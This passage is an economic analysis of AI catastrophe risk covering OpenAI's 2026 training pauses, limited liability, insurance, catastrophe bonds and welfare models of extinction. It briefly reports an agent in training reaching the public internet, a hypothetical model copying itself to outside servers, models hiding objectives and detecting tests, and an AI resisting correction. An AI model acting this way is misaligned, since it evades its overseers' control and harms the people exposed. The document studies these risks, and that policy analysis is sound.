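*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same figures, notes that another writer, Greenblatt, also gave 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. This is a second opinion, not a measurement. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. If we use a lower figure and lower the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity doesn't change, so the timing results are more robust than the 8 percent.

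They still depend on early safety research protecting later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Nick Bostrom argues that stronger models make safety research more productive, which favours a later pause. But in Gan's main comparison, the best date to start the pause moves substantially only if early knowledge also becomes less useful over time.

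Slowing down can raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches development from 18 to 30 months by limiting research computing adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. The monthly cap also limits the total risk only weakly. Gan's ceiling, about 1.6 percent a month for each company, would by itself allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The actual figure is much lower, at 8 percent, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

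### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

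The smaller runs give OpenAI information before it commits to the full run. They cost less, and OpenAI could change or cancel the full run after a bad result. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also introduced a rule requiring staff to stop a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Such a rule may cause some unnecessary stops, but it is meant to reduce the chance of missing a danger.

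The second pause began after an agent in training reached the public internet on 20 September. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not do this. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences to look for others. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

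IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the most advanced models now train without live internet access. OpenAI's attacks on its own systems had found configuration errors and previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Without the pause, this information would probably have come later, and perhaps at greater cost.

OpenAI has not disclosed enough to calculate whether the pauses were worth their cost. In August it said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum. It said its new monitoring needs roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, an expense that continues after training restarts. The accounts of the two pauses omit how many chips stood idle and how many moved to other work, what the abandoned model had cost, how far the pauses delayed product releases and how much revenue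 the company lost. They also include no estimate of how far the hazard fell.

The cost of a two-week delay depends on whether the income also ends two weeks later. If the example programme's release slips by two weeks and all five years of income shift with it, the developer loses about $150m in today's money. If the income will instead end on a fixed date because a rival releases a better system, the developer loses two weeks of sales, or about $460m before discounting. Neither figure includes the cost of idle equipment or lost customers.

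### What rivals do to the value of waiting

The most common objection to pausing is that competitors will not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, and that neither company was stopping altogether. A developer that waits for better information may lose its customers to a rival before it has an answer.

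For the example programme, waiting a year for a perfect test before release is worthwhile as long as rivals take less than about 31 percent of the income. Above that share, releasing at once has the higher expected value, although a fifth of the systems released this way would be dangerous. If the test is imperfect, a smaller loss of income is enough to make the wait not worthwhile.

A rival can also cause the harm that the developer was trying to prevent. Suppose a government counts all the harm from a failure but only this developer's income as a gain. If the developer withholds a dangerous system, it gives up $38bn of expected income and prevents $98bn of expected harm, both in today's money. But if there is more than a 61 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous system in its place, the lost income exceeds the expected harm prevented. This favours an agreement that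 binds both developers, because the same test is worth far more when neither can replace the other's withheld system.

Marginal Revolution raises the same objection about countries, pointing to rivals with less reliable safety procedures, and adds that a central regulator might push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted, because it relies partly on copying American models and methods. The United States could pause for part of that year and speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. Poor security also weakens the case for racing, since a rival could steal a new model soon after its developers finished it.

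Gan's one-year limit on delay represents this rival in the model, but the rival never reacts to a pause. A real rival might speed up when the leader pauses, leaving less time, or pause too, leaving more time in which the regulator could consider stricter ceilings. The one-year limit is also an estimate, so a policy that uses the full year has no margin if the true limit is shorter.

A government can prepare to pause without deciding to do so. IFP, an American policy institute, examines the case for building an "option to pace" and supports some preparation, while warning that slowing AI also delays its benefits. The AI Futures Project recommends testing the rules and compliance checks in advance. This preparation costs much less than a pause and would save time if a pause became urgent. But it has little value if competition would prevent the government from ever using it.

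## What do the company, its investors and its insurers leave out?

A developer that expects others to bear most of the harm may gain nothing from even a perfect test before release. Most companies can expect this if the harm is large enough, because the law limits how much of the loss they have to bear. Investors' and insurers' losses are also limited, so every private valuation of the programme may omit a large part of L.

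### Where the company's loss stops

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own its shares. If it owes more than it has, its creditors and the people it has harmed divide what is left. The shareholders lose the value of their shares, but nobody can pursue their houses or savings. This rule, limited liability, lets people invest in businesses they don't control. It also caps the loss in the company's own calculation:

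Company's loss = the smaller of L and A

Here A is the value of everything a court could take from the company. Suppose the developer of the example programme has $50bn of assets, the hazard is 1 percent a year and a failure does $1tn of harm. The developer and someone who bore the whole loss would value the programme differently:

Developer: 6.85 − 0.0203 × 50 = +$5.8bn

Whole loss: 6.85 − 0.0203 × 1,000 = −$13.5bn

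Neither figure includes what customers gain beyond the price they pay.

| Hazard per earning year | Expected NPV if the developer can lose at most $50bn ($bn) | Expected NPV with the whole $1tn counted ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 1% | +5.8 | −13.5 |
| 2% | +4.2 | −33.7 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −90.2 |

The developer would go ahead at any hazard up to about 4.7 percent, while someone who bore the whole loss would stop at about 0.35 percent. The developer's limit is the same whether L is $60bn or $60tn, so the fat tail that made the average loss hard to calculate has almost no effect on the company's decision.

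A very large company has more to lose, which gives its shareholders a strong reason to avoid a failure that would destroy it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5tn, counting all the shares it has promised to issue. But most of that value is expected future profit, which would disappear in such a failure and leave victims nothing to collect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had $131.7bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of June and had agreed to pay around $450bn for computing over the next seven to ten years. In a bankruptcy, victims would compete with those computing suppliers for whatever remained.

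### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the theory, much of which comes from the economist Steven Shavell. Liability should make a company spend on safety until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A company that can pay for only part of the harm counts only that part, so it spends too little on safety.

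Suppose a safeguard would cut the example programme's hazard from 1 to 0.1 percent a year. It would be worth $18.9bn in today's money to a developer that bore the whole $1tn loss, but only $1.5bn to one with $50bn to lose. If the safeguard cost $5bn, the second developer would turn it down.

Randolph Beard, another economist, found that a dollar spent on safety costs a company's owners less than a dollar. If the company goes bankrupt, its victims take whatever it has left, so money it has already spent on safety comes partly out of their compensation. If bankruptcy were 50 percent likely, a dollar of safety would cost the owners 50 cents, and they might even spend too much. With the example programme's 2.9 percent chance of a safety failure, it costs them about 97 cents. As Shavell pointed out, the effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it does little to correct the problem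 for rare catastrophes.

When the victims of a safety failure are customers, markets can partly substitute for liability, because people avoid products they believe to be unsafe. Bystanders can't exert this pressure because they don't buy the product. In one of Trout's examples, an AI model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down, and the victims may never have heard of the developer.

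A government can require a judgment-proof company to hold more assets or to buy liability insurance. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, and that Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

The insurance has to be compulsory because the developer gains nothing from buying it. If L is $1tn and the developer has $50bn of cover, the victims take the $50bn and then the developer's own assets, so its owners lose their whole investment despite having paid premiums for years.

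Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for a rare loss through regular premiums. If it had to carry $200bn of cover, priced at the expected loss, it would pay $2bn a year at a hazard of 1 percent and $0.2bn a year at 0.1 percent. The safeguard would then be worth $5.2bn to the developer, just enough to justify spending the $5bn.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making developers pay in advance for some of the uncollectable harm. Damages normally match the harm done, but courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter. As Trout and colleagues describe the proposal, Weil would expand punitive damages so that a developer that causes a near miss also pays for the catastrophe that might have happened.

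In the example, $950bn of the $1tn loss is beyond the developer's means. If there were 50 near misses for every failure, each would have to carry punitive damages of

$950bn ÷ 50 = $19bn

The developer could pay that. But the earlier probability tree had only one incident of limited harm for every failure, so the developer would have to pay the full $950bn for each incident, which is as uncollectable as the original loss. Stopped attempts were 15 times as common as failures, but they usually cause no injury that anyone could sue over. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that first cause many smaller incidents, each harmful enough to sue over but with damages the developer can pay.

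American law is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that did $1bn of damage could then lead to about $9bn in punitive damages, less than half of what the example needs. A court would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that didn't happen, from the same disputed figures everyone else uses.

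Insurers would prefer the opposite reform, which is to limit or bar punitive damages. Trout and colleagues note that this would make liability easier to insure, but that scholars disagree about which approach would leave society better off. Perhaps the most serious objection is that a developer facing a $19bn penalty for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, and risk analysts already have too few records of near misses.

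### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, is unusually frank about these risks for a document meant to raise money. In it, the company warns of catastrophic or existential risks, particularly if people misuse, replicate or weaponise advanced systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to the Associated Press report in Mint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledges this concern among its own staff.

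The passages on testing matter more to a valuer because they concern whether anyone can estimate h. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a September draft in which Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan reports that in the public version, Anthropic warns that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

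The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a further warning that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, when the company might have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. CBS News reports that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. According to NDTV Profit, the company says that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. A valuer who accepted all this would give less weight to the company's clean test results and not assume that h stays constant from one model to the next.

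Wang and Soni also report that Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear but said it believed the market would reward safe systems. The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. The judgment-proof problem would lead us to expect unclear returns. Safety research may have a large return, but most of it comes from sparing other people harm, which earns the company no revenue.

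National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

These warnings are weak evidence of how large the risk is. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to list every danger, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. Business Standard argues that such a statement does the company no harm at flotation and helps to create interest in the shares. thezvi complains instead that the prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as a routine matter. A valuer cannot use a warning in the formula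 if it comes without a probability or a sum of money.

### Why the share price is poor evidence

Despite the warnings, investors paid $83 a share for 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5bn in all. Observer reports that seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26bn of shares at the same price. The shares closed at $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December.

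It is tempting to conclude that investors consider a catastrophe very unlikely. But even a substantial hazard would be hard to detect in the price. A common formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is

Value = next year's profit ÷ (r + h − g)

where r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate and h is the yearly chance that the shares become worthless. With r at 10 percent, g at 6 percent and no hazard, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. A hazard of 1 percent lowers that to 20 times, a fall of a fifth. Cutting the growth forecast from 6 to 5 percent has exactly the same effect, so an outsider can't tell which of the two investors had in mind. Anthropic's shares rose by 65 percent in the eight days between their low and their record, which would swamp a change of that size. Business Standard attributes one fall of 8.5 percent to worries about spending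 on AI.

Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so a failure that ruins the company costs them the same whether it costs outsiders $10bn or $100tn. The share price could at best reflect the chance of the company's ruin, not the size of the harm to outsiders.

Extinction would leave even less trace. Suppose a share will be worth S and a bond B if humanity survives, and both will be worth nothing if it doesn't. With a probability q of extinction, and leaving aside other risks, an investor compares

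(1 − q) × S with (1 − q) × B

The factor 1 − q cancels, so someone who puts q at 20 percent makes the same choice as someone who puts it at zero. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if everyone died. A pessimist also can't profit from a contract that pays out after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Betting against the shares would make money only if other investors became frightened before the catastrophe.

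### Can other market prices reveal the odds?

Interest rates are a slightly better place to look. People who think they may not be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save, which should push up the return that lenders demand. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

impatience + q + η × growth in consumption

where q is now the yearly chance of extinction and η is the same measure of risk aversion as in Weitzman's argument. If η is 2, an extra half a percentage point of expected growth raises the rate as much as an extra 1 percent chance of extinction. Many investors who take extinction from AI seriously also expect AI to speed up growth, so a high interest rate could reflect their hopes as easily as their fears.

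For catastrophes that people survive, the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang tried a more ambitious method in 2013. They built a model of an economy in which sudden shocks destroy part of the capital stock, then looked for the frequency and sizes of shock that would best explain the data on growth, interest rates and share returns. The reasoning is that investors who fear such shocks will hold shares only if shares pay more than safe bonds. In a simple version with one size of shock, and without everyday fluctuations, the extra return is

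λ × b × [(1 − b)^(−η) − 1]

Here λ is the yearly chance of a shock, and b is the fraction of consumption and share values that it destroys. Suppose b is 40 percent and shares return 5 percentage points a year more than bonds. The chance of a shock must then be about 3.4 percent a year if η is 3, but only 1.1 percent if η is 5, because more cautious investors demand the same reward for a smaller risk.

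So the same market prices support estimates that differ by a factor of three, even when the size of the shock is assumed. The method also assumes that investors know the odds, which is the point in dispute for AI. Its estimates cover shocks from every cause, including wars and financial crises. It can't be extended to extinction, because as b approaches 100 percent, the formula gives an infinite extra return for any λ above zero.

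### How an insurer would price the failure

An insurance premium would be more direct evidence, since an insurer has to price a specified event. The premium has to cover expected claims and the cost of the capital the insurer holds for a bad year. That capital cost is small for ordinary risks but very large for a single rare catastrophe.

One hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. Another sells a $10bn policy to the developer of the example programme, at a hazard of 1 percent. Each holds enough capital to pay its claims in 99.9 percent of years, and its investors want 6 percent a year on that capital, on top of what it earns in safe bonds.

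| | 10,000 houses | One AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total cover | $3bn | $10bn |
| Expected claims a year | $3m | $100m |
| Capital held | $3.1m | $9.3bn |
| Premium, before running costs | $3.2m | $660m |
| Premium ÷ expected claims | 1.06 | 6.6 |

House fires are largely independent, so the first insurer needs to hold only enough money for 21 fires. The second will pay either nothing or $10bn, so it must hold almost the full $10bn.

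This makes compulsory cover cost much more than the losses it is expected to pay. If premiums equalled the expected loss, the developer could buy about $287bn of cover before they used up its $5.8bn of expected NPV. At 6.6 times the expected loss, it could buy only about $44bn. A mandate might therefore stop a programme because of the cost of idle capital, even if the expected harm alone would not justify stopping it.

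The calculation also needs an annual probability of failure. If three insurers estimate it at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, their expected claims on the $10bn policy are $10m, $100m and $1bn a year, and the developer will naturally buy from the first. The insurer most likely to win the business is therefore the one most likely to have underestimated the risk, which economists call the winner's curse.

Past losses are little help in correcting the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues propose pricing imagined scenarios as well. In their model, this gives better estimates than past losses alone, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of doing so. But a disaster that nobody has imagined still adds nothing to the premium unless the insurer includes an arbitrary margin for it.

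### Exclusions, mutuals and catastrophe bonds

Many insurers already carry AI risk that they haven't priced. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude specified losses from their policies. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding risks that the industry can't yet insure, such as a defect in one developer's model that causes losses for many of its customers at once. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the customers or the people they have harmed.

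Developers have had trouble buying insurance too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300m of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. That insurance would cover 0.03 percent of a $1tn failure. Setting aside investors' money would add nothing to the assets that victims could already claim.

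Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to cover each other's catastrophes, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members would have a reason to inspect each other's safeguards because they might have to pay for a rival's failure, and they could share the cost of safety research that none would fund alone. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Mint, gives this idea some support by warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them.

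The same warning applies to a weakness in the pool, though. If five developers each promised $20bn, the pool could pay a tenth of a $1tn loss. But if the failure also cut their revenue and share prices, some might be unable to pay when victims needed the money. A pool of paid-in cash would be safer but cost more.

A catastrophe bond passes the risk to investors instead. They put, say, $1bn into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which then pays claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) expects that large AI incidents could create a market for such bonds, and argues that they would reduce the danger of insurers failing together. The money is already in the trust, so the disaster can't stop the investors from paying. But the full amount has to be set aside, as it was for the $10bn policy, and Trout and colleagues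 estimate that these bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market.

Some writers hope that trading in the bonds would reveal the probability of an AI catastrophe. A bond tied to a defined event would be better evidence than a share price, but a yield 7 percentage points above the safe rate would not imply a hazard of 7 percent, because investors also want compensation for bearing the risk. Trout and colleagues add that outsiders know far less about the systems than the developers do, so someone would first have to carry out a costly risk assessment. This market could not price extinction either.

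### The nuclear model

Governments faced this problem in the 1950s, when private investors wouldn't build nuclear reactors because an accident could bring claims for more than their companies were worth. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable, so victims didn't have to prove carelessness, and combined private insurance with a government guarantee. In the current scheme, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500m, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn, and the government covers the rest. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. The Paris Convention, an international agreement, requires layers of cover totalling at least €1.5bn.

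These sums are small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The two private layers in the United States would cover about 8 percent of the estimated $170bn cost of Fukushima. If the same limits applied to the example programme and the developer had to pay the whole $13.5bn, the programme would be worth $6.6bn to the developer, compared with $5.8bn when it could lose $50bn. The cap would leave the public with an expected loss of $20bn in today's money.

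A government could charge for that protection. At a hazard of 1 percent, the expected cost of covering the remaining $986.5bn is $9.9bn a year, compared with an income of $12bn. The developer would not start the programme if it had to pay that much, and taxpayers would be subsidising it if the charge were lower.

Trout and colleagues answer that governments already carry this risk, because they can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal guarantee at least lets them ask for something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or premiums. In exchange, the government could give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models. Trout and colleagues also point out that Price-Anderson has made the US government a modest profit. That is weak evidence that the guarantee is priced correctly, since an insurer of rare disasters tends to look profitable until one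 happens. They are more critical of the federal terrorism insurance programme, calling it a straight subsidy and citing evidence that it made policyholders less careful.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits, as its supporters acknowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a reactor accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. A radiation leak has a location and an operator, but if an economic collapse began with a faulty model, a court may find it much harder to decide whether it was one insured event and whose policy covers it.

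### Would insurance make AI safer?

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Suppose the example developer has a policy that covers the full $50bn cost of a failure for a fixed premium. The safeguard that was worth $1.5bn to the uninsured developer is now worth only $0.6bn, from the income it would save. If the insurer can observe the hazard and adjust the premium, the value returns to $1.5bn. Whether insurance improves safety therefore depends heavily on what the insurer can observe and how it responds.

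Trout reviews a long dispute over how often insurers improve safety. Insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for research and audited their customers. They have also cut prices to win business, failed to cooperate with each other and encouraged customers to comply superficially or withhold information. He concludes that insurers have the most room to improve safety where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than customers, because markets put little pressure on companies to prevent such accidents. An AI safety failure fits that description well, but he doesn't think a voluntary insurance market would produce the improvement.

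He therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised mutual. None could use an insurer that it alone owned. He thinks a broad requirement for shallow cover would be worse. A single insurer would avoid the winner's curse because it couldn't lose customers to a careless competitor. But it would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and as a mutual it would belong to the companies it was supposed to police.

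In a wider plan from 2026, Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions in cover to businesses that use AI agents by 2030 if they share incident data, agree on standards and base prices on tests of the systems. They want to use this market to test ways of insuring the developers' own catastrophe risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea but didn't fund his 2025 article.

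Both papers acknowledge serious difficulties. The length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so loss records go out of date before insurers have enough of them. Insurance also can't influence people who set out to cause harm, because they can't insure themselves against their own attacks. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, draw on cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance can regulate AI safety only to a limited extent.

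An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, much as the company can lose no more than its assets. If private insurers covered $13.5bn of a $1tn failure, the safeguard that cuts the hazard from 1 to 0.1 percent would save them about $250m in expected claims, in today's money. The insurers would have reason to insist on the safeguard only if it cost the developer very little. The government would probably have to make a $5bn safeguard a condition of the guarantee to get it built.

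## What does the sum look like for society as a whole?

A government that values the example programme has to count all the harm, including any that the developer and its insurers would not pay for. It also has to count gains that go to other people, such as cheaper goods and new medicines. If human extinction counts as a loss of $80,000tn, the roughly $3.6bn that the programme earns beyond its costs in each earning year would justify a yearly chance of extinction of only about 1 in 22 million. Yet writers who have done the sum for humanity as a whole have found that, under some assumptions, one-off risks of 33 percent or 97 percent are worth taking. They count far larger gains than one company's income, and they disagree about what those gains are worth.

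### From cash to welfare

Cash is a good enough measure when the changes are small. It fails when a technology might make everyone fifty times richer or kill everyone, because an extra dollar is worth less to a person who already has plenty. Economists therefore convert consumption into welfare with a utility function and add up the welfare. The usual function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η), or ū + ln c when η is 1

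Here c is consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and η is the measure of risk aversion from Weitzman's argument, which determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as c rises. Death is assigned a utility of zero, so the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates ū from the value of a statistical life, $10m. Spread over the 40 years that a middle-aged American might still live, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. Setting the value of a year of life today to 6 gives a ū of 6 when η is 1, 7 when η is 2 and 6.5 when η is 3. The table shows the largest chance of death worth accepting for an immediate and permanent rise in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay the same.

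| Consumption multiplied by | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinity | Anything below 100% | 14% | 8% |

With η at 2, utility can never exceed 7, so life with unlimited wealth is only a sixth better than life today. With η at 1, utility has no upper limit, and a person should take almost any gamble if the prize is large enough. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of η above 1.

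### Growth bought with a chance of extinction

Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it, then switches it off and keeps the standard of living it has reached. Another year of running it raises consumption by a fraction g in every future year, but with probability δ there are no future years. The number of people and the length of the future multiply both the gain and the loss, so they cancel. Society should continue for as long as

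δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10.

If η is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, and consumption must rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If η is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today. Society then stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction. If η is 3, it stops in less than two and a half years, with a 2 percent risk.

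The 33 percent also depends on the yearly hazard, which Jones says he made up. If the hazard is above 1.67 percent a year, society shouldn't start the AI at all, whatever the value of η. At 2 percent, for example, 6 times the hazard is 12 percent, which is more than 10 percent.

His other model needs no yearly hazard. Society takes a single chance of immediate extinction, and if it survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. People discount the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and have a 1 percent yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, so the combined rate is 2 percent. With η at 2, total welfare is the value of living at the ceiling for ever, minus a shortfall that shrinks faster when consumption grows faster:

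Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's (2025) slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, give the limit for an η of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That is right for an η of 3, but the limit for an η of 2 is more than twice as high.

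The last column assumes that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The limit then rises above 25 percent even for very cautious people. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and to an individual, a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. But Jones assumes that the medical gain happens and that it reaches everybody at once. A valuer who accepts a 25 percent risk on this basis is relying more on a forecast about medicine than on one about growth.

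### Why another model tolerates only 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask almost the same question and reach a much stricter answer. They consider an AI that takes over running the economy and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. In their preferred case, where η is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent, a planner who wants the best for humanity would accept a one-off chance of extinction only if it was below 0.28 percent. With η at 1, the limit is 45 percent.

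Growiec and Prettner's limit is lower than Jones's 4.9 percent mainly because they value life more highly. Their η lies between two of Jones's values and their AI brings three times as much growth, which should otherwise make their limit higher. Jones bases the value of life on what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead give zero utility to consumption at the bare minimum for survival, and their results imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum. On that scale, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If average consumption were $47,000 a year, this would mean that people could survive on $1 a year and that each year of life was worth about $20m.

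Using Jones's value of life in the same formula, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Setting the minimum at one-sixteenth of today's consumption would have the same effect. The 0.28 percent limit therefore shows little about AI, and a government that uses $10m per life elsewhere would be inconsistent if it adopted that limit. But Jones's figure has the usual weakness of a value of a statistical life, because people might want much more than it implies in return for accepting a 5 percent chance that everybody dies.

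Unlike Jones's one-off gamble, Growiec and Prettner's model allows extinction to come later. An AI might start with good goals and then resist correction when those goals turn out to be flawed. In their preferred case, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to end humanity, provided it took at least 196 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28 percent of total welfare, so the 196-year minimum is the same limit in another form. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to accept extinction on those terms is objecting to the discount rate. If the hazard instead kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never accept the AI.

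### How much to spend on prevention

In 2025 Jones turned from whether to build the AI to how much to spend on making it safer. Jones assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time, and that half of this risk cannot be removed. Spending a year's GDP is assumed to remove half of the rest, lowering the total from 1 to 0.75 percent. Jones also values a life at $10m, or 180 years of consumption, sets η to 2, and gives no weight to people not yet born.

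With these inputs, the first dollar spent on prevention buys about $4.23 worth of safety. Later dollars buy less, because the easiest reductions come first and because people miss each further dollar of consumption more. If s is the share of GDP spent each year, the best share satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The sum is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent or if a life is worth $5m. It rises to 29.5 percent if people care about future generations enough to triple what is at stake.

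Two comparisons make such large shares less surprising. At $10m a life, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per head. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range. The inputs were the initial risk (0 to 2 percent), the share of that risk that spending could remove (0 to 100 percent), the fraction of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove (0 to 99 percent), the value of a life ($5m to $15m), and the time available (5 to 20 years).

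| Version | Average best share of GDP | Simulations where zero is best | Simulations where at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Some concern for future people | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other inputs at their central values, this happens if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent, or if prevention is less than about a quarter as effective as Jones assumes. Spending nothing was best in a third of the simulations, so a high value of life doesn't guarantee that prevention is worth paying for.

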